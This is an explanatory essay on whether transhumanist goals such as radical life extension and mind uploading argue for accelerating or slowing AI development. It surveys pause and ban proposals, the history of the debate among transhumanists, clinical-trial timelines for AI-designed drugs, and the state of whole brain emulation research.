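# Whether transhumanist goals such as mind uploading favour accelerating or slowing AI development

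## The goals, the choice and who disagrees

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957. In a passage quoted on the California Transhumanist Party's website, he wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself". A typical transhumanist would see a drug that gave a ninety-year-old the body of a twenty-five-year-old as the same kind of medical advance as a vaccine, only larger.

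Many transhumanists expect advanced AI to make goals such as mind uploading achievable. Some of them also expect it to kill everyone. A fifty-year-old who hopes to see the year 2500 therefore has to decide whether to want AI sooner or later. If AI comes late, they will probably have died of ordinary causes, but if it comes before anyone knows how to make it safe, it may kill them and everyone else.

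### The goals

Radical life extension means medicine that slows or reverses ageing enough for people to live for centuries. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) supposes that rejuvenation therapies hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. People who faced that risk indefinitely would live about 1,400 years on average and die mostly of accidents and other external causes.

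Nobody needs to get all of that at once. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy each year. Suppose a man of 70 has 15 years of expected life left. A year later he has used up one of them, but if research in that year added 14 months, he is now 71 with 15 years and two months left. If this happens every year, his expected date of death keeps receding. The most important thing for him is to stay alive until the next therapy arrives.

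Mind uploading is more radical. It would copy a particular person's mind to a computer through whole brain emulation, which means scanning the brain and running a computer model that reproduces the whole brain's activity from its measured structure. Technicians might, for example, preserve a dying woman's brain in chemicals, slice and image it, rebuild its wiring in software and start the program. If everything worked, something with her memories would wake up. Bostrom mentions the further attraction that periodic backups would let an uploaded person survive the loss of the computer.

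Brain preservation is storing a brain after legal death, by cooling or chemical fixation, in the hope of later revival or uploading. The best-known form is cryonics, which uses cold. A team cools the body soon after death and keeps it in liquid nitrogen, though nobody yet knows how to revive the patient. Unlike the other goals, brain preservation is something people can sign up for today. It also has supporters on both sides of old arguments about AI. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed whether AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, but "We Agree: Get Froze" is the heading of a chapter on cryonics in their collected debate.

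### What "faster" and "slower" can mean

The AI at issue is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including medical research. Launch is the moment someone puts it to general use. Bostrom treats launch as a single event to keep his models simple, but concedes that it may be a gradual series of deployments. The risk of catastrophe is the probability that launch kills everyone now alive, or the expected share of people it kills. A 10% risk can therefore mean a one-in-ten chance that nobody survives or a launch that would on average kill a tenth of the population, although few people would feel the same about the two.

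"Slowing AI" is a phrase for at least four policies, and people often attack one while their opponents are defending another.

In a slowdown, researchers keep working at a lower pace. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the main Western AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". He said the companies want the option of acting later, with a third party's support.

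A pause temporarily stops AI development or release, and its supporters disagree about when it should happen. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. AI developers largely ignored it, as Axios noted in *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). Bostrom's approach, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

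A ban only on superintelligence would leave lesser AI legal, including most of what hospitals and drug companies use now. More than 800 people signed a call for one in October 2025, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Under their conditions, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the ban would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. How much a ban forbids depends on how it defines superintelligence. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition includes systems that only match people, so a patient hoping for AI-designed therapies could lose a lot under the act.

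In September 2026, Sanders's office announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The permanence matters a great deal to a transhumanist, because a ban with no end date or condition would deny everyone whatever only superintelligence could have provided, while the loss from a thirty-year ban would be the lives of people who died during it.

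"Accelerating" is just as loose. It can mean putting more money, people and computing power into general AI research, or releasing a finished system immediately when others would test it for longer. Often it only means opposing pauses and bans, so that AI development continues at its present speed. Some people want to speed up medical AI but slow down general-purpose AI.

Commenters on Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) raised this ambiguity. One, titotal, pointed out that an accelerationist, taken literally, thinks AI is moving too slowly, and asked Barnett how fast it should go. Another, Guy Raveh, proposed speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models. Barnett rejected this because he expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health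 than general-purpose agents that can take over many kinds of work. Medical progress, he argues, needs manufacturing, distribution and whole supporting industries as well as discoveries. He gives the example that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced the MRI scanner, which depended on large plants for liquefying helium. He thinks the same abilities make general agents both useful and dangerous, which would mean that anyone who wants the medical progress also has to face the risk.

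### How the dispute began among transhumanists

The argument over speed started inside the movement, and Yudkowsky has taken both sides. In 1997, as a teenager, he believed that a superintelligence would be moral, and he set out to prove that creating one was the right thing to do. He gives a self-critical account of this in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. His early belief favours speed, because if superintelligence will be good whatever its makers do, a delay saves nobody and people die in the meantime who could have been saved.

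By January 2001 this belief had begun to weaken. On the Extropians mailing list, an early meeting place for transhumanists, Jim Fehlinger had written that Yudkowsky did not care what became of humanity so long as it survived long enough to produce a superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, listing what had stayed constant in his thinking since he first heard of the Singularity, the transhumanists' word for the arrival of smarter-than-human minds. He wrote that one of the primary moral reasons for it was to stop the deaths of 150,000 people a day. (Bostrom's figure for 2026 is 170,000.) Yudkowsky also listed the positions he had changed, including that he had "moved from NO to YES" on whether a friendly superintelligence might take additional effort to create, and had moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008.

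Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that the admission did not slow him down at first. In 2001 he knew in principle that a superintelligence could turn out badly, but he did not feel that it could really happen, much as a teenager who skips the seat belt knows about car accidents. He had argued carefully for continuing "at full speed" and for tolerating the risk of acting on incomplete knowledge. In late 2002 he worked out what his 1997 AI proposals would have done if anyone had managed to build them, and concluded that the risk he had wanted to take would have killed him. He then adopted the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

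He still thought that 150,000 deaths a day were a horror and that superintelligence might end them. He reversed his advice because he had changed his estimate of how hard it is to build a superintelligence that does not kill people.

Readers of the 2008 essay raised most of the objections that both camps still use. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented that making AI friendly would take longer than making it powerful, so a group that insisted on safety first would lose to groups that did not, and its work would probably not matter. His own aim was to maximise the safety of whichever powerful AI came first. Vladimir Nesov replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. A reader writing as Yvain asked how much safety research is enough, meaning the point at which going ahead has a better expected result than further study. Bostrom's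 2026 paper is largely an attempt to calculate that point.

Other transhumanists never accepted the premise. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed that advanced AI carried risks, possibly existential ones. But he did not accept the claim, which he attributed to Yudkowsky's institute, that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably lead to disaster. He complained that he could find no clear argument for this claim and had to construct one himself.

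Yudkowsky's institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moved further towards supporting a halt. Its *2024 Communications Strategy* gave its objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2026 Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien marked the book's anniversary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* by giving away a thousand copies and describing themselves as "still being alive and fighting".

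MIRI kept its transhumanist goals through this change. The title of its summary of a treaty it drafted includes the words "Premature Creation". Truthdig's hostile article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes a 2024 MIRI report as saying that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". The critic offers the line as evidence of a hidden agenda, but it is also what one would expect from people who kept their hopes of 2001 and changed their minds about the danger.

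### Where they stand now

Barnett favours acceleration, chiefly because he expects it to bring faster medical progress and greater prosperity to the billions of people now alive. With Erdil and Besiroglu, he has also written against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), on the website of the company Mechanize. Bostrom also judges by the interests of people now alive, but for many settings of his model he would move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before launch. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

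Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down the AI companies first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, they name enhancing human intelligence as the most promising of several routes to take afterwards. The smarter researchers would then work out how to build superintelligence safely. A reader of the 2008 essay found a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky already said he would like research organisations to pursue human enhancement, and complained that nobody would pay for it.

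Technoprogressives, who are transhumanists committed to democratic control of new technology, tend towards caution for their own reasons. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, James Hughes (2026) revisits the bioethicist Nick Agar's 2010 argument that radically enhanced humans could become a hostile and alien ruling class. Hughes, one of the four opponents Agar named, still thinks Agar was wrong about gradually enhanced people, but now considers the argument a strong one against creating alien machine minds.

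It is unclear how many transhumanists hold each view, because there appears to be no published survey that asks transhumanists, longevity researchers or cryonics members how fast they want AI to develop. Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely US voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, and Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. But those answers are a poor guide to transhumanists' views, because most voters don't share goals such as living for centuries.

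People who have published their reasons disagree on three questions. The first is whether AI would cure ageing or make uploading possible within the lifetimes of people now alive, and whether slower methods would achieve this anyway. The second is how dangerous AI is. Barnett puts the probability that AI directly causes human extinction very low, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The third is how much a delay would reduce the risk. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He believes real delays are more like the second case, while Yudkowsky and Soares believe that without a halt no one will survive to benefit from a cure.

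## How much radical life extension depends on advanced AI

People who want AI sooner so that they can live longer expect it to produce working rejuvenation therapies within a few years, and they expect ordinary medical research to take too long. Both expectations depend on the steps needed to get a therapy to patients. Biologists have to work out what goes wrong in an ageing body, and someone has to design a treatment that corrects it. Doctors then test the treatment in people, and if it works, companies have to manufacture it in quantity and someone has to pay for it. Superintelligence would greatly speed up some of these steps but hardly affect others.

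### Amodei's forecast

The best-known optimistic case is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, run as millions of copies, and be able to order materials and direct experiments through laboratory robots or human technicians. He predicts such an AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

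The AI Amodei describes would speed up research roughly tenfold. If human researchers alone would need 60 years to reverse ageing, nobody who is now 70 would live to see it. With this AI, someone who is now 70 would be about 76 when it happened.

He starts from the claim that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing, gene editing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Successful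 projects have often been small and poorly funded, so a lack of money probably didn't delay the discoveries. Since most of them don't depend on one another, millions of AIs could pursue many at once.

Amodei's argument about discovery is good, but his argument about lifespan is weaker. He notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, so doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend". But a large part of that rise came from keeping infants and children alive, which raises the average age at death without making anyone age more slowly. The trend is therefore weak evidence that people can reach 150.

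Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". Cells and animals take time to grow, many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and trials in people can take years. So even on his account, patients would wait several years after the AI's launch.

### Understanding ageing

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty argues that biology is limited more by slow experiments and a lack of good data than by a lack of intelligence. Almost every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Ageing takes a lifetime, so researchers can't follow it from start to finish in one person within a normal project.

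Much of the relevant biology is also unknown. Biologists still can't say what hundreds of genes do in *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe. If they move a plant gene into it, they can't reliably predict whether the cell will make a working protein. The effects of genetic changes are even harder to predict in mice. When researchers deleted a gene called Akt1, about 40% of the mice died as newborns and the rest appeared normal, because other proteins can compensate for the missing one. Ageing involves thousands of such genes in hundreds of kinds of cell.

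McCarty doubts that a superintelligence could reach its full potential in biology until someone collects better data. Amodei agrees that slow experiments and poor data are obstacles, but expects AI to find ways around them, for instance by learning in a dish what used to require live animals. McCarty's own proposals suggest that this is possible. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, against about 20 for *E. coli*, so switching to it would save time in many experiments. A clever enough researcher would find more such shortcuts. But mice live for two or three years, and testing whether a treatment makes old mice live longer requires waiting for the untreated ones to die.

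### Designing the drug

AI has already measurably sped up drug design. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs that the company links to ageing. The company used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks, TNIK, and to design the molecule. Its discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. A review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, puts the usual time at three to five years.

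The trials have taken longer than the drug's design. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the placebo group was so small that its true average could be anywhere from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* describes the quality-of-life results as "largely inconclusive".

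In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a much larger trial. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), about 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are due in October 2029. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if all goes well. Even if AI had found the target's inhibitor in an afternoon, patients would get the drug only about 18 months sooner.

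Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. Dermatology Times reports that about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on placebo. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reports that it also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug, in a direct comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

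Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics simulations and aimed at a target that biologists already knew. Its head of research rejects the title "first AI-approved drug". Either way, Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even a successful drug for a disease in which doctors can see results within weeks will have taken about seven years to get from identification to a regulatory decision.

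Other AI drugs have failed. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) describes a Verge Genomics treatment for the nerve disease ALS that never got beyond an early trial. She also notes that AI drugs have done better than others in first-phase trials, which mainly test safety, but may not keep this advantage in later ones. By September 2025, investors had put more than $18 billion into companies that promised to speed up drug development with AI, and 75 of their drugs or vaccines were entering trials, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). As of October 2026, none had full FDA approval.

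This record is much better evidence of how long trials take than of how good a superintelligence's drugs would be. Drugs now in late trials came from the tools of several years ago, and Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* makes the related point that most of the experimental work on a drug is over before its trials begin.

### Trials in people

AIAIAI.FYI gives the FDA's figures for a normal drug's clinical trials. The first phase takes several months, and about 70% of drugs pass. The second tests for signs that the drug works. It takes up to two years, and about a third pass. The third compares the drug with the alternative in hundreds or thousands of patients. It takes one to four years, and 25% to 30% pass. Together, these rates mean that about 6% of drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

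A superintelligence would probably choose much better drug candidates, which would save the years that companies now spend on drugs that don't work. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might then take one year. Ruxandra Teslo disagrees in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, arguing that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. Her extreme example is ageing, where researchers would have to follow large numbers of patients for decades to show an effect on mortality or lasting health. The expense has discouraged investors from funding therapies that target ageing directly.

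Whether testing a life-extension therapy would take decades depends on how strong the therapy is. About 2% of Americans aged 70 die within a year. Suppose a trial gives 1,000 of them a therapy that returns their risk of death to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, the level Bostrom assumes in his model, and gives another 1,000 a placebo. After a year, about 20 people in the placebo group would have died, and probably one or none in the treated group, a difference large enough to see without statistical analysis.

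It would be far harder to show that a therapy works if it cut the death rate by only a tenth. The same trial would produce about 20 deaths without the therapy and 18 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to record about 2,800 deaths, which means following roughly 25,000 seventy-year-olds for five years.

Teslo's objection is strongest against modest therapies, which are the only kind anyone has now. It has less force against the therapies transhumanists hope for, but it still applies, because a one-year trial can't show that the benefit lasts or that the treatment doesn't cause cancer ten years later. A 75-year-old might sensibly accept that uncertainty, but a healthy 30-year-old who could wait for better evidence probably shouldn't.

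Regulators would also have to agree to shorter trials. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies will push for shorter and smaller trials as AI produces more drug candidates, and warns the FDA against accepting weaker evidence because discovery is faster. So far trials have been getting longer, and the consultancy Bain & Company, in *How to break through pharma's innovation bottleneck with AI*, estimates that they have lengthened by more than a third in ten years. AI can help reduce the time spent on administration, and Perrigo (2026), in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials*, profiles Formation Bio, a company trying to do this.

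Covid-19 vaccines show roughly how fast trials can go when governments are desperate. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Nearly all of those eleven months went on testing and manufacturing. The trial could finish quickly because unvaccinated people were catching the disease every day.

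### Rejuvenation without superintelligence

No trial has yet shown that a treatment makes people live longer by slowing ageing. The best human evidence is indirect. In CALERIE, a two-year American trial with 220 healthy adults, researchers asked one group to eat 25% fewer calories, and its members cut about half that much. A blood test that estimates the pace of ageing showed a slowing of 2% to 3%, while two other widely used tests showed no significant change. Nobody knows whether the participants will live any longer. TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, would take about six years and 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. It would count new age-related diseases as well as deaths, because a trial that counted only deaths would take too long.

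Partial cellular reprogramming is more ambitious. The biologist Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to turn adult cells back into something like embryonic ones. Fully reprogramming cells inside a living person would be dangerous, because they could lose their identity and form tumours. Partial reprogramming runs the process for a limited time, in the hope that an old nerve cell becomes a younger nerve cell.

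ER-100, from the Boston company Life Biosciences, uses three of the four genes and leaves out c-Myc, the one most closely linked to cancer. A doctor injects it into the eye, and the patient takes a daily antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes an April 2026 injection in California into the left eye of a man in his early seventies who had had glaucoma for decades.

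The first results came in October. Park (2026) reports in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that the treatment appeared safe in the three people who had received it, and that two showed early signs of better vision. The Chinese outlet 红星新闻 reports in *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026) that the trial's independent safety board has approved tripling the dose for the next group.

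Three patients are too few to show that the treatment works, and the eye is an unusually easy place to start because it is small and closed off, and doctors can look straight into it. A treatment for the whole body would have to reach the brain, the heart and the blood vessels without starting a tumour in any of them. Still, ER-100 came out of long research in the Harvard laboratory of David Sinclair, one of the company's founders, with no superintelligence involved. It is at least possible that people will reverse ageing on their own.

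It is unclear how long radical life extension would take without advanced AI. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* discusses Eroom's law, the finding that the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled about every nine years since the 1950s, which amounts to about a hundredfold increase over 60 years. If the trend continues, a 70-year-old today has little chance of seeing radical life extension without advanced AI. A 20-year-old depends on AI much less, because ordinary research has 60 or more years to succeed.

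### Manufacture and access

People already die of curable diseases because they can't afford treatment or they live too far from a clinic. Critics of the optimistic case doubt that a company that owned a cure for ageing would treat the poor any better. Amodei answers that AI could speed up growth in poorer countries, but he accepts that sharing the benefits would take deliberate effort.

The rollout of Covid-19 vaccines supports the critics. At the end of 2021, a year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. But the vaccines eventually reached most of the world. Governments would also have a reason to provide life-extending therapy, since keeping citizens healthy would save much of what they now spend on pensions and care. A pill that any chemical plant can make could spread in a few years, while a treatment that doctors had to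 tailor to each patient might remain available only to the rich for decades.

Barnett's argument for faster AI development rests on benefits to billions of people, so it would be much weaker if a cure reached only a tenth of them in its first decade. Such a slow rollout would matter little to a wealthy longevity enthusiast concerned only with their own chances.

### Narrow or general AI

If specialised tools could do most of the medical work, transhumanists could have life-extending therapies without the danger of more general AI. Guy Raveh's proposal to speed up tools such as AlphaFold while slowing down language models relies on this. Barnett replied that general agents would do far more good because medicine needs the support of a whole economy, but that the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous.

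The discoveries so far support Raveh's view, because none of them needed general-purpose AI. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes how researchers found halicin, an antibiotic, with a neural network trained only to predict which molecules kill bacteria. Rentosertib, zasocitinib and GB-0895 also came from specialised software. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, and is now testing it in two late-stage trials, with results due from late 2028.

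But these tools have mostly sped up design, which was never the slowest step. In Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered*, Rachel DeVay Jacobson, co-founder of Powerhouse Biology, says AI has made drug discovery more efficient without making the drugs work noticeably better in patients. Amodei agrees with Barnett about what would change this. He says people most often misread his forecast as being about AI as a tool for analysing data, when he means a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything human biologists do.

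McCarty's essay describes a laboratory at the Crick Institute in London that spent six months finding out why an experiment kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme reaction. A protein-prediction program could not have found the leak, because it has no information about the laboratory's equipment. A general agent might have found it if it had cameras and robot hands and could recognise the equipment as a possible cause.

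Barnett is right that narrow tools don't address most of the remaining delay, but general agents wouldn't necessarily remove all of it. They could recruit patients faster, write the regulatory filings and design the factories, but a trial that treats patients for a year would still take at least a year.

His claim that usefulness and danger have the same source is also only partly true. It fits the virtual biologist, since an AI that can order materials and direct a laboratory on its own could misuse both. It doesn't fit the neural network that found halicin, which was useful but couldn't threaten anyone by itself. A narrow tool would still be extremely dangerous, though, if it designed viruses as fluently as today's chatbots write English.

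Some people who favour a pause on AI suggest exempting life-extension research, partly because this would make the pause easier to accept. They admit that nobody could guarantee that the exempted work would not contribute to general AI. The exemption would help younger people most. Narrow tools will probably keep producing treatments for one disease at a time, and someone of 30 can wait to see whether these add up to radical life extension. For people of 70 to benefit, researchers would have to understand ageing, design a therapy and test it within about 15 years. Barnett's argument for general agents is much stronger in their case.

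### How long after superintelligence?

The wait between launch and a therapy that a 70-year-old could use would be roughly 4 to 20 years. The estimates below assume that launch goes well, and they are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding ageing | 0 years | 5 years | Whether an approach that biologists already have, such as reprogramming, turns out to be right |
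| Design and animal tests | 1 year | 4 years | How long animals have to live before the results are clear |
| Human trials and approval | 2 years | 8 years | How strong the therapy is and how much proof regulators want |
| Manufacture and delivery | 1 year | 3 years | Whether the therapy is a simple drug or a tailored treatment |
| **Total** | **4 years** | **20 years** | |

Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years falls in the lower half of this range. The fast case requires almost everything to go right, including regulators accepting one or two years of dramatic results instead of long follow-up. The slow case is roughly what happens if superintelligence does brilliant science but institutions work much as they do now.

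The wait could be a year or two shorter than the fast case if dying people take a promising therapy before its trials finish, perhaps in a country with looser rules. It could also exceed the range if ageing turns out to be dozens of separate problems that each need their own treatment. Even then, the first few treatments might keep some patients alive long enough to receive later ones, and these early gains also affect the best launch date.

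The two cases differ greatly for a 70-year-old. At current American death rates, about nine in ten 70-year-olds live another 4 years and roughly three-quarters live another 10, but fewer than a third live another 20. The wait begins only at launch, so anyone who is 70 today also has to survive until then.

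## Mind uploading: what it needs and whether it should come before superintelligence

A 70-year-old who might not live through a 20-year wait for rejuvenation could hope for uploading instead. It doesn't depend on a cure for ageing, because technicians would scan the brain after death and the copy would have no body to wear out. Uploading also seems to offer transhumanists a way to avoid choosing between speed and safety. If scientists could upload people before anyone built superintelligence, the uploads might help make superintelligence safe. Someone who wanted to live for centuries could therefore support brain research while opposing faster AI. This plan fails if superintelligence is built before uploading works, and AI development is currently far ahead of uploading research.

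### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Most work on uploading still follows the plan in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which is to scan a brain, turn the scan into a software model and run the model. The model has to be an emulation, meaning that it reproduces the brain's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model might imitate the writer's style well, but if a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

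Scanning destroys the brain, because technicians have to slice it to photograph the inside. The workshop's participants agreed that the images would need to show details as small as 5 nanometres across. Electron microscopes come close, but their grey images show the shape of a synapse (a connection between two neurons) but very little of its chemistry. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its normal size. Ordinary light microscopes can then show the synapses, and coloured labels can mark particular proteins.

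The main obstacle to scanning a human brain is the size of the job. The brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Manufacturers now make a few hundred such research microscopes a year. The memo describes many of its figures as rough and worked out with an AI model.

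Turning the scan into a model is harder. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes, which can take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. Modellers then have to work out how strong each synapse is and how readily each neuron fires. Dead tissue doesn't show neurons firing, so they also need recordings from living brains. The best recordings in mice capture about a million of the brain's 70 million neurons at once, and nobody expects to record every neuron in a living human brain in the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which they can't yet do reliably.

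The model also has to change as a brain does. When people learn, their synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear over minutes to weeks, and biologists don't know the rules governing these changes well enough to reproduce them. They would like to watch the same synapses change in an intact brain over several days, but microscopes with enough resolution destroy the tissue. A model without these rules might behave plausibly for a few minutes but couldn't form a new memory, so it would be almost worthless to someone who wants centuries more life. Slightly wrong rules could also do a lot of damage. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and even a change in one gene can alter people's moods or how they learn. According to the memo, uploading could easily produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

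The main obstacle to running the model is cost. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours, mainly because of delays in moving data between chips. The memo estimates that a realistic emulation running at normal speed would need about 20,000 H100s, a common AI chip, because it has to hold the state of every synapse in memory. Renting them would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. If the annual price halved every two years, it would take about 26 years to fall to $50,000. An upload could be stored until then without experiencing the wait, as long as someone preserved the files.

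### What researchers have emulated so far

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete since 1986 | Crawls in a virtual world but can't learn |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Reproduces parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About a cubic millimetre, with checking unfinished | Covers single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
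| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre | Has the right number of neurons but mostly guessed wiring |

The largest complete wiring map, or connectome, so far appears to be that of a male fruit fly, which an international team released in September 2026. It covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and contains 166,700 neurons (WebWire, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*). A human brain has about half a million times as many. The map also lets biologists compare male and female brains synapse by synapse, the main use described in the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

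Flies are also where researchers have come closest to a working emulation. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the wiring of a female fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and adjusted a single number, the overall strength of the connections, by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in a pattern reasonably close to recordings from real flies. The result is impressive given how little information the model used, but it tests only one reflex. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the team silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere.

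In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards a banana, stopping to clean dust off its antennae and starting to eat. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more limited result. Engineers connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. Signals from a few neurons triggered turning, walking, grooming or eating, and software already trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The engineers set by hand how strongly each of those neurons affected the body. The fly's visual system was active but had so little effect on its behaviour that the company calls it "decorative", and the model largely left out hunger, hormones and learning.

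Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk proves little about the brain model controlling it. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they attached the wiring of a roundworm to a virtual fly's body and trained the connection between them until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that a random network might do as well in Eon's fly. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

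The male fly map prompted more such demonstrations, including a fly that plays the video game Beat Saber. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that its creator had trained it on a single song and that it hardly used its eyes. The paper also notes that flies' brains are wired much alike and the wiring largely determines what they do, while in the mammalian cortex much more depends on learning. This difference matters a great deal for uploading, because someone who wants to be uploaded cares most about what they have learned, such as their memories and the people they know. Even a perfect emulation of a fly would not show whether a scan can capture these.

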